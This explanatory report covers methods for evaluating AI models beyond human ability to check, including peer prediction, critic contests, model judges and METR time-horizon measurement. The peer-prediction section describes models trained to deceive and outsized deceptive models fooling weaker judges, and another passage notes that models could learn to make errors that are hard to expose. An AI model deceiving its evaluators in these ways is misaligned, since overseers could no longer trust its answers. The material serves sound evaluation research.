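If there are four options and q is 5%, the model is wrong on 15% of questions and right on 85%. A model that guessed at random would choose the flagged option a quarter of the time, which correctly gives an accuracy of 25%.

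A flag carries less information than a full answer. To match the precision of n full answers, the examiner needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) flags, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. With four options and 85% accuracy, matching 100 full answers takes 335 flags, and the estimate is still uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. The examiner needs far more flags when there are many options and the model is weak. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, matching 100 full answers takes 7,100 flags.

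Yin and colleagues encountered this problem when a model sorted 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. They estimated its accuracy at 19.4% from full answers and 10.8% from flags alone. On medical abstracts, a task with fewer categories and more data, the two estimates were 70.4% and 68.8%. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, gave 69.7% and the smallest uncertainty. An examiner who can get a few full answers should therefore collect them as well as flags.

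Yin and colleagues generated the flags in these tests from known answers, not from the judgments of real specialists, who would sometimes reject a correct option. If specialists did this 5% of the time on a test with four options and made no other errors, a model with a true accuracy of 85% would appear to have 81%, and a perfect model would appear to have 95%.

Choosing the specialist at random matters just as much. If experts could flag whichever option they liked, they would tend to pick the most obviously wrong one, which a model would also avoid. A model that chose it only 1% of the time would seem 97% accurate, however often it confused the other three. The same bias can arise if specialists reply "not sure" to the harder options and the examiner drops those questions.

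The method also needs answer options that match the experts' specialties, which few tests have. Yin and colleagues suggest also using it for software debugging, where each engineer may be able to rule out their own component as the source of a fault. The method is poorly suited to open-ended work such as a treatment plan, which has no list of options to rule out.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

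All these methods assume that each question has one right answer. That assumption may be false when informed experts still disagree after the examiner has corrected slips and supplied missing facts. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to ratings of whether conversations were safe. The method treated legitimate minority opinions as evidence that the raters were incompetent, and it assigned too high a probability to conversations being unsafe.

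The alternative is to keep the whole distribution of answers. Suppose six of ten physicians would refer a patient to hospital and four would not. The examiner can ask the model what share would refer, and score its reply against each physician's vote using the Brier score, where lower is better. A reply of 60% averages 0.24, while a reply of 100% averages 0.40. A majority key would give both replies full marks. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the distribution because it distinguishes a model that made a mistake from one that sided with a minority of physicians.

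Measuring how expert opinion is distributed takes many experts. If 60% of experts favor an answer, an examiner needs to ask about 90 of them to estimate that share to within ten points. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every split was one against one, which is too little data to tell whether opinion was evenly divided. It may be more practical to measure the distribution for a few important questions and remove the other disputed questions from the test.

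The examiner should also exclude careless mistakes from the distribution of expert answers, since a model shouldn't get credit for predicting how many physicians will misread a chart. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) compares two ways to define an annotator's error. The first counts any label that differs from the consensus as an error, while the second compares each label with the annotator's own validated interpretation, which can catch careless mistakes without treating a minority view as wrong. On a medical test, asking each physician to confirm their answer later would also catch these mistakes.

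A high score against a distribution key means that the model predicts the spread of physicians' opinions well, but the physicians may all be wrong. An examiner who wants to know whether the patient should go to hospital would still have to find out what happened to similar patients.

### A model that has learned the panel's mistakes

A majority vote removes many of the slips that individual experts make, but it keeps the mistakes that most of them share. A model trained on many experts' work can do the same. It will then score above every individual expert against the panel's key, even on questions where the whole panel is wrong.

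Suppose a panel's key for 100 yes-or-no questions is right on 90 and wrong on 10:

| Solver | Matches the key where it is right | Matches the key where it is wrong | Score against the key | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average panel member | 83 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 90% | 86% |
| Model that learned the panel's mistakes | 84 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 94% | 84% |
| Model with independent mistakes | 87 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 89% | 95% |

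Ranking the three by score reverses their true order. The first model appears to beat the experts by four points but is two points worse, and the second model, which is much better than the experts, appears slightly worse. The certification method would also fail, because the first model repeats the majority's mistakes. The method would treat 94% as a minimum for that model's accuracy, although the true figure is 84%.

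The comparison is also a little unfair to the second model because each panel member helped to write the key. The examiner can correct for this by scoring each expert against a key made from the other members' votes. To remove the mistakes that panel members share, the examiner needs evidence from outside the panel, such as biopsy results or a second panel from a country with different training and guidelines. If a model's lead over the experts shrinks sharply against the second panel's key, the model has probably learned the first panel's habits.

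## Grading answers that nobody can check in full

A pharmacist who couldn't have written a 40-page treatment review can still confirm that page 12 gives double the safe dose. Evaluators can find specific errors like this one, called witnesses, by comparing a model's answers with each other or by having models search one another's work. An answer can still be wrong when the search finds no errors, so evaluators also have to work out how much more to trust an answer after such a search.

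### Contradictions between a model's own answers

The best chess programs are far stronger than any human player, so a grandmaster can't reliably correct their assessment of a position. But anyone can see that a program has made a mistake if it rates one position as winning and an equivalent position as losing. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found a chess program that contradicted itself this way. They also found that GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would improve and later get worse, although a record can't get worse.

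Consistency checks rely on facts that hold whatever the right answer is. Once neither side can castle, mirroring a chess position from left to right doesn't change either player's prospects, so the assessment should stay the same. A player with only one legal move has the same prospects before and after making it. In forecasting, the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely to happen by March than by June of the same year.

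A contradiction between forecasts shows that the forecaster could have done better, even before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of failing. Lowering both figures by 10 points makes them add up to 100%. The two Brier scores, for which lower is better, then total 0.32 instead of 0.34 if the bill passes, and 0.72 instead of 0.74 if it fails. The correction helps either way, although the evaluator still can't tell which original forecast was further from the truth.

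The same idea works for advice. An evaluator can give a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, or list the medicines in a different order, and see whether the recommended dose changes. The model should answer each version in a separate session so that it can't copy its earlier answer. The evaluator should also decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a contradiction, since a chess program that estimates a 61% chance of winning for one board and 62% for its reflection has not made a serious mistake.

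Passing consistency checks is weak evidence of skill. A chess program that called every position even would never contradict itself, and neither would a forecaster who gave every event and its opposite a 50% chance. A superhuman program may contradict itself more often than either. Developers can also remove contradictions without making a model much better, for example by having a chess program assess both a board and its reflection and report the average. Consistency checks are useful for finding particular mistakes, but evaluators shouldn't rank models by how few contradictions they produce.

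### A contest over named errors

Many wrong answers don't contradict anything else the model has said, so somebody has to look for the mistake. Marro and colleagues give this job to other models and ask people only to settle disputes. Each round of their protocol has a questioner and an answerer:

1. The questioner writes a question in an assigned field, along with its own answer. It can criticise and revise its work up to five times before submitting it.
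2. The answerer can object that the question is badly posed or that the questioner's own answer is wrong. If the objection succeeds, the organisers discard the question.
3. The answerer submits an answer or gives up, in which case the questioner wins.
4. The questioner either accepts the answer, which makes the answerer the winner, or names a specific error and gives the evidence for it.
5. The two models debate the alleged error for up to five turns each, and either can concede early.
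6. The models not involved in the round vote on that error alone. A unanimous verdict stands, and people decide the rest. If they can't decide, the round doesn't count.

The second step prevents a questioner from winning with a question that has no answer. The questioner can also object that an answer leaves out too many steps for anyone to check, which prevents an answerer from winning by being vague. Trivial complaints about notation fail, and so does a complaint that names the wrong error, even if the judges notice a different error in the answer. This last rule limits the judges' work, but it also allows an answer to win when the judges know it is wrong.

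A judge can sometimes confirm an error without reading the rest of the answer. In one dispute, an answer about a type of mathematical operator measured the operator's size as the square root of the sum of the squares of certain numbers, and called this the trace norm. For this kind of operator, the trace norm is the sum of those numbers' absolute values. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the answer's measure gives 5 and the trace norm is 7, so the name is wrong. The answerer conceded, and several judges upheld the complaint. GPT-3.5 voted for the answerer, although its explanation called the complaint valid.

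Marro and colleagues tested the protocol on eight models. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, and the other seven attempted it, making 2,464 possible answers to 352 questions. After the organisers removed invalid questions, 1,897 results remained. The answerer gave up in 78 of these. Questioners accepted 1,201 of the other 1,819 answers and challenged 618, and most of the challenges succeeded.

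People had to settle only 44 of those disputes. They ruled on 186 claims in all, including objections to questions and claims from trial runs. This took about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim. At that rate, checking every answer would have taken about 900 hours, and reading a long proof properly can take much longer than half an hour. The adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use language models to understand a problem, and they could skip questions outside their field.

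The drawback of this saving is that nobody checked the 1,201 answers that the questioners accepted. Each of those answers had only one critic, and a weak questioner may accept a wrong answer because it can't find the error. An evaluator could have every model in the test criticise every answer. A cheaper safeguard is to pick 50 accepted answers at random and pay experts to check them in full, where they still can. If four are wrong, roughly 8% of all accepted answers probably are too.

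### What the contest's results show

Marro and colleagues used a statistical model to turn the wins and losses into a score for each model. The resulting ranking had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results in three mathematics contests. Correlations this high are easier to get when models differ enormously in ability, as these eight did. Four were leading models of late 2025, three were older or smaller, and GPT-3.5 was far behind. A method that sorted the models into these three groups but ordered them at random within each group would average a rank correlation of 0.83 with the true order.

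The protocol may be better than that, but these correlations don't show it. They are good evidence that it can tell a strong model from a weak one, which testers can already do in simpler ways. The wide range of ability also helps explain why scores from some of the questions predicted 92% of the outcomes on the others, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answerer would win. A more useful trial would use eight models of similar strength and problems whose answers the organisers knew but kept hidden.

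Marro and colleagues couldn't test judges on answers beyond all human understanding, so they replaced the human final judges with weak models, including GPT-3.5. The ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. If weak judges can settle disputes between much stronger models, people might be able to do the same for models stronger than themselves.

This evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. Because people had settled only 44 disputes about answers, replacing their verdicts couldn't have changed many of the 1,897 results. The weak models' rate of agreement with people on those disputes is a better measure, and Marro and colleagues report that it was also consistent. But debates can be very easy to judge, as when the answerer admits the mistake. GPT-3.5 still misjudged one such debate, the trace norm dispute.

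The experiment also covers only errors that other models found and people could understand. An answer far beyond human ability might contain an error that takes 200 pages to explain, which no person could confirm in half an hour, or one that no existing model can detect. Marro and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and the risk that models will learn to make errors that are hard to expose. They define correctness relative to the critics, the judges and the time available, so an answer that passes today may fail next year. Organisers should therefore keep every answer and have new critics look for errors in the old ones. If a new critic overturns many of last year's accepted answers, last year's scores were too high.

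### How much trust a surviving answer earns

Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and critics expose 80% of the wrong ones without ever bringing down a correct one. All 70 correct answers survive, along with six wrong ones. A surviving answer is therefore right with a probability of 70/76, or about 92%. In general, if a share w of the answers is wrong and critics expose a share d of those, the probability is

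(1 − w) / (1 − w × d).

The result depends heavily on how hard the questions are:

| Share of wrong answers exposed | Survivors that are right if 30% of answers are wrong | Survivors that are right if 60% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 77% |
| 50% | 82% | 57% |
| 20% | 74% | 45% |
| None | 70% | 40% |

The critics in the top row are equally good in both columns, but their approval is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct on the harder questions. In practice the difference is probably larger, since errors in harder work also tend to be harder to find. An evaluator who tested critics on contest problems and then used them on unsolved research problems would trust the answers they approved too much.

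Critics who share the solver's blind spots similarly make surviving answers less trustworthy. Suppose half of the 30 wrong answers come from a misconception that every critic also has. Nobody challenges those 15, and the critics expose 12 of the other 15. That leaves 70 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so a surviving answer is right about 80% of the time instead of 92%.

Adding another critic from the same background hardly helps. If the second critic catches 80% of the errors that the first one missed outside their shared blind spot, the figure rises from 80% to 82%, and no number of such critics could raise it much further. Without the shared misconception, the second critic would have raised it from 92% to 98%. Models trained on largely the same text are likely to share some misconceptions, so an evaluator should prefer critics from different developers and add a person or a program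 that works in a different way.

To use the formula, an evaluator has to estimate what share of errors the critics find. The usual method is to plant errors in correct answers and count how many the critics find. This can be badly misleading, because the critics in the example might find 80% of planted errors even though they find only 40% of the solver's own. A better method is to give the solver problems with known answers, such as those built backwards from a solution, and measure what share of its own mistakes the critics find.

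Evaluators can also use two critics to estimate how many answers are wrong without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose one critic finds 20 wrong answers, the other finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists. The second critic found 15 of the first critic's 20, or 75%. If it also found about 75% of all the wrong answers, there are about 24. Together, the critics found 23, so only one seems to be missing. But if the model had made ten more mistakes that neither critic could recognise, both lists would be the same. The estimate is therefore only a minimum when the critics tend to miss the same mistakes.

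False alarms do less harm to the reliability of the surviving answers. If the critics also get 5% of the correct answers rejected in the original example, about 92% of the surviving answers are still correct. But the model's score falls because it loses 3.5 of its 70 correct answers. The score may fall most for a model that uses an unusual but correct method, since critics and judges are more likely to mistake its work for an error.

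### Scoring answers by how well they predict one another

Some methods don't require anyone to find an error. One is *peer prediction*, which economists developed to encourage honest reports when nobody can check them. It scores each person by how much their answer helps to predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) adapted it to language models.

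Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer. The answer it read earns a score of

log(probability after reading / probability before reading).

The procedure repeats this for every pair of answers, often with several predictors, and averages the results.

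Suppose several models are asked whether two drugs are safe together, and one replies that they are dangerous because they slow the same liver enzyme. The predictor gives this reply a probability of 20% at first, and 50% after reading another model's detailed account of how the body breaks down both drugs. That account scores log(50/20), or 0.92. A vague answer that "it depends on the patient" might raise the probability only from 20% to 21%, for a score of 0.05. A confident but false claim that the drugs don't interact might lower it to 10%, for a score of −0.69. Real probabilities for whole sentences are far smaller, but only the ratio affects the score.

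Qiu and colleagues explain that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who fails can't easily predict the correct solution. The method therefore rewards detail as well as honesty. They prove that under their scoring rule, honesty is each participant's best strategy if everyone else is honest, and that no other equilibrium gives them a higher score on average. The proof assumes that all participants and predictors start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. They also prove an approximate version for participants who start with different beliefs, provided that the groups of participants and predictors are large and varied enough.

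These guarantees apply to a model that responds to the score, either because developers train it on the score or because it reasons about how to get a high one. They don't establish that a model that has never encountered the scoring rule will be honest. A model can also be honest in the proof's sense and still be wrong, for example by sincerely repeating an outdated rule.

The experiments are still encouraging. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even when the predictor had only 135 million parameters. They also compared how well peer prediction and ordinary model judges recognised honest models. The judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than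 a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the gap grew.

Model size is an imperfect stand-in for superhuman ability. A large model instructed to deceive usually makes claims that somebody could refute, and other models in the group still answer honestly. Peer prediction is much less reliable when most of the group is mistaken rather than deceptive. Suppose four models give one-word answers, and three of them have learned the same false rule about a drug. Those three answers help to predict one another, while the only correct answer makes them seem less likely, so the best model gets the lowest score.

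Peer prediction might still reward the correct model if that model explains its answer in full. If it writes that many sources repeat an outdated rule and explains what the rule says, the predictor may be able to guess the other three answers. Evaluators should therefore ask for reasons instead of one-word answers. It would also be sensible to try the method first on old questions that experts widely got wrong, and see whether the models that know the modern answer score highest.

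### Using a model as the judge

Asking a model judge to grade the whole answer is much simpler than running a contest or a prediction scheme, and cheap enough to do thousands of times. But researchers have found that such judges tend to prefer longer answers and can be swayed by the order of the answers. Results from Qiu and colleagues also suggest that a stronger model can deceive the judge. A judge that does worse than guessing would rank the deceptive models above the honest ones.

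Marro and colleagues reduced these problems by asking the judge whether a single step of a proof is wrong. Style has less room to matter there than in a judgement of the whole proof. They also hid the models' names when they compared the judges with people, so that a judge couldn't favour a well-known model or its own developer.

A judge needs testing like any other model, and consistency checks are a good start. Suppose an evaluator shows a judge 100 pairs of answers in both orders, and the judge changes its preference in 20 of them. If one answer in each pair is better, the judge was wrong once in each of those 20 pairs, so at most 90% of its 200 verdicts were right. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass this check. The evaluator should therefore add pairs with a known winner in which the worse answer is longer, better written or more confident. If the judge often picks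 the worse answer, its verdicts on pairs without a known winner deserve little trust.

Agreement with people is a useful test of a judge only where people are reliable. For answers that people can't grade, an evaluator can test the judge on the hardest problems with known solutions and measure how quickly its accuracy falls as the problems get harder. Extending that trend to even harder problems is still a guess. It is safer to treat the judge's verdict on those problems as a reason to examine an answer more closely, and to require a witness before marking the answer wrong.

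### When the answer is a matter of judgment

Some answers can be poor even though they contain few demonstrable errors. A research proposal, for example, can be free of mistakes and still waste a year of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using the preferences of experienced researchers in that field as the answer key.

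Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. To make the key more reliable, the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the key on 77% of these pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60%.

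With 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points either way. The model is probably worse than the researchers at predicting these preferences, and it may be no better than chance, since random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%.

It is less clear what the test measures. A model that could foresee which proposal would lead to a discovery would lose a point whenever the researchers preferred the other one. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Keeping only confident judgments also removes the contested proposals, which may be where good judgment matters most. Fable 5's score suggests that it doesn't fully share these researchers' preferences. This is probably a weakness, but only the results of the proposed research could confirm that.

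Other benchmarks use larger or more objective answer keys. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' scores for soundness. With that many balanced yes-or-no judgments, random guessing would usually score within three points of 50%. But conference reviewers see a finished paper, so their scores may partly reflect how well the work was done, which nobody could have known from the proposal. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations as its standard. Leading models predicted this poorly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research, since a fashionable topic can attract them too.

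Models do much better when they can try out their ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a small model, such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results. These findings are consistent with the TASTE results, because an agent that can train a model for 30 minutes, measure the effect and try again has less need to know in advance which idea is good. Judgment matters more when an experiment takes a year and only one of two ideas can be tested.

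METR has tried to measure this kind of skill more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

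METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both judgments can be right only if the bar is lower than being useful to METR, or if they cover different models. The change in rating suggests that models are improving at open-ended work, but it rests on the opinions of a few specialists. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research and one of conceptual reasoning.

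An evaluator can make such tasks less dependent on opinion by grading the checkable parts separately. For example, an evaluator can rewrite a philosophical argument so that it has the same logical form but a less popular conclusion. A model that judges only the logic should give both versions the same score. An AI-designed evaluation can also fail in ways that anyone can confirm. Testers can run it on models whose order of ability they already know, submit a program that cheats, and have a specialist check a sample of its answer key. If a weak model beats a strong one, or the cheating program passes, testers have a specific fault to investigate, whatever they think of the design. People would still have to decide whether an evaluation that passes these tests measures anything worth knowing.

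## Measuring difficulty when people cannot do the task

If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, we can't tell how capable it is without knowing how hard the tasks are. Evaluators used to judge difficulty by having experts try the tasks. When few or no people can finish them, evaluators can instead estimate how much human effort each task would take, or infer difficulty from which models succeed. Effort estimates use a unit that everyone understands, but they become guesses once people can't do the work. Inferring difficulty from model results avoids this problem because no person has to solve the tasks, though values on the resulting scale have no obvious meaning.

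### Timing people

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of human effort. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the models and try to finish each task as quickly as possible. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the product of their times is 64 and its cube root is 4, so METR records the task as taking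 four hours.

Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of β. For a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, it gives 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. This model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour. METR (2026) warns that the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% one, because the same two parameters fix the whole curve.

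A model can pass some tasks near its 50% horizon every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to each project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

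### Too few long tasks

The suite METR used until May 2026 had 228 tasks. METR reports that 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

That was enough while models were failing at one-hour tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally but gives simpler evidence that the model was strong. It solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time.

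METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

With so little data at the top, a few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a few machine learning tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

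Because of the curve's shape, a model's measured horizon can even fall when the model does better. In another check, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for short tasks and then drop steeply. Evaluators should plot the actual success rates beside the curve and check how much the horizon changes under a different curve.

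### Errors in the human times

METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of its tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. It compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore take four hours or 64.

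The lengths of the longest tasks on the list are probably overestimated, because overestimating a task's length is one way it gets ranked among the longest. If an evaluator guesses the lengths of 100 tasks that all take four hours, a few will be labelled as 16-hour tasks, and a model that can do four hours' work will pass them. METR tried to correct for this and estimated that the leading models' time horizons should be about 30% lower, but it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

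Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose a fourth person had tried the task above and given up, but would have finished after 16 hours. Including that time would raise the geometric mean from 4 hours to 5.7. METR's method drops the failure and makes the task look shorter than it is, which lowers the horizon of every model that passes it. An evaluator can instead record the failure as "longer than" the time the person spent. Medical statisticians do the same with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

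In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how much such errors matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 12-hour horizon into about 5 or 28 hours. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

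The doubling time is stable because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easy ones, and progress would look slower than it was.

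The choice of tasks has changed the trend more than errors in the human times have. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the set of models also changed slightly. The existing data are also a poor basis for forecasting the trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different curves to METR's results. The curves fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

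### A new suite with mostly estimated times

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's new results under a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the suite's human completion times are estimates. He also reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

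This is good evidence that models can do much longer tasks than they could a year ago, but the number of hours is less certain than the earlier figures for short tasks. Estimates can also make steady progress look like acceleration if experts overestimate long tasks more than short ones. Suppose experts are right about five-hour tasks but guess 80 hours for tasks that take 40. If the best models improve from five hours to 40 in a year, their horizon doubles three times, or once every four months. Measured by the guesses, it rises from five hours to 80, doubling four times, or once every three months.

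METR could reduce this risk by paying people to complete a random sample of the estimated tasks, but a 40-hour task would take each person a week. Estimates for even longer tasks are very rough. For example, Epoch AI estimates that rebuilding one MirrorCode program would take 2 to 17 weeks.

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but these may not be independent evidence for the original trend. In a reply quoted by the AI newsletter Transformer, a critic of METR's chart objects that many of the human times in those other subjects are also annotators' guesses, and that developers train their models heavily for the same benchmarks. If so, the trends share some of their errors.

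Cotra questions whether very long tasks are hard in the same way as short ones. Several people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging between them, because each step depends on the last. But most projects that would take one person a month can be split into parts, and METR already doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, models that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to complete projects of any size, and a longer time horizon would mean little. Cotra expects this to be only partly true, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

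One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. A task that is easy to divide among people would then count as short. This seems a better definition of difficulty, but it is even harder to measure because testers would have to hire whole teams.

Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some subjects, such as the research mathematics of First Proof. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR itself found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding video. An evaluator who wants to measure difficulty in human hours should first check that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

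### Inferring difficulty from results

An item response model estimates difficulty without timing anyone. Exam boards use such models to compare students who sat different papers. In the simplest version, each solver has one ability, each task has one difficulty, and

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A solver one point above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one a point below succeeds 27% of the time. METR's curve is similar but uses the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR gets the human times from people before any model attempts the task, while an item response model estimates abilities and difficulties together from the results.

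Suppose an evaluator has two models and two tasks that nobody on the team can do, but whose answers a program can check:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 passes in 20 attempts | 10 passes in 20 attempts |
| Model B | 10 passes in 20 attempts | Not yet run |

A model's ability minus a task's difficulty equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's passes to its failures on that task. Model A passed Task 1 four times as often as it failed, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so A's ability is 1.39 points above that task's difficulty. A's ability equals the difficulty of Task 2, and B's ability equals the difficulty of Task 1. If the evaluator sets Task 1 at zero, B is also at zero, and A and Task 2 are both at 1.39.

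The evaluator now has a difficulty for each task and can predict a result. B's ability is 1.39 points below the difficulty of Task 2, so B should pass it about 20% of the time, or in four of 20 attempts. If B passes 15 times instead, the two tasks probably require different skills, and a single ability for each model isn't enough to describe its performance on both.

Real scales need many more tasks, since 20 attempts leave each of these gaps uncertain by about a point either way. Adding attempts at the same task helps less than it seems to, because the results tend to match. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An evaluator with money for 1,000 attempts should usually spread them over more tasks.

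### Tasks that every model solves, or none does

If every model always fails a task, its difficulty can't be estimated precisely. Suppose the best model has an ability of zero and fails a task ten times in a row. That would happen 62% of the time if the task's difficulty were 3, 94% of the time if it were 5, and 99.95% of the time if it were 10. The results therefore make a low difficulty unlikely but set no upper limit. The task could be slightly beyond today's models or broken.

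A task that every model always passes could be arbitrarily easy, and a model that passes every task could have any ability above a certain level. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports this problem in tests of how well the model solves tasks without writing out its reasoning. The model had almost saturated the tests, so the estimate of its time horizon ranges from eight minutes to an hour.

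Fast progress can also leave the middle of the scale without tasks. Suppose last year's models pass some of 50 easy tasks and none of 50 hard ones, while this year's models pass all the easy tasks and some of the hard ones. The evaluator can rank the models within each year and tell that the new ones are better. But the results would fit a gap of six points between the two years about as well as a gap of 20. To measure the gap, the evaluator needs tasks of intermediate difficulty that models from both years sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

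Statistical software often reports an ability estimate even when the test results are uninformative. Many programs keep every estimate finite by assuming that extreme values are unlikely, and the estimate then mostly reflects that assumption. METR's calculations used to include a penalty on steep curves. When METR removed it as a mistake in March 2026, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. An evaluator can check for this by doubling and halving the assumed spread of difficulties. If a model's estimated ability changes substantially, the test is too easy or too hard to measure that model.

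### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and compared it with how long the tasks take people. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that this is roughly true for most task lengths, but that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold jumps.

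They checked their curve on groups of tasks that they had left out when fitting it. It predicted the results better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it did better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same answers, so the flat stretch matters mainly for measuring past AI progress. It also suggests that difficulty could level off or rise sharply somewhere above 16 hours, where METR has too few tasks to find out.

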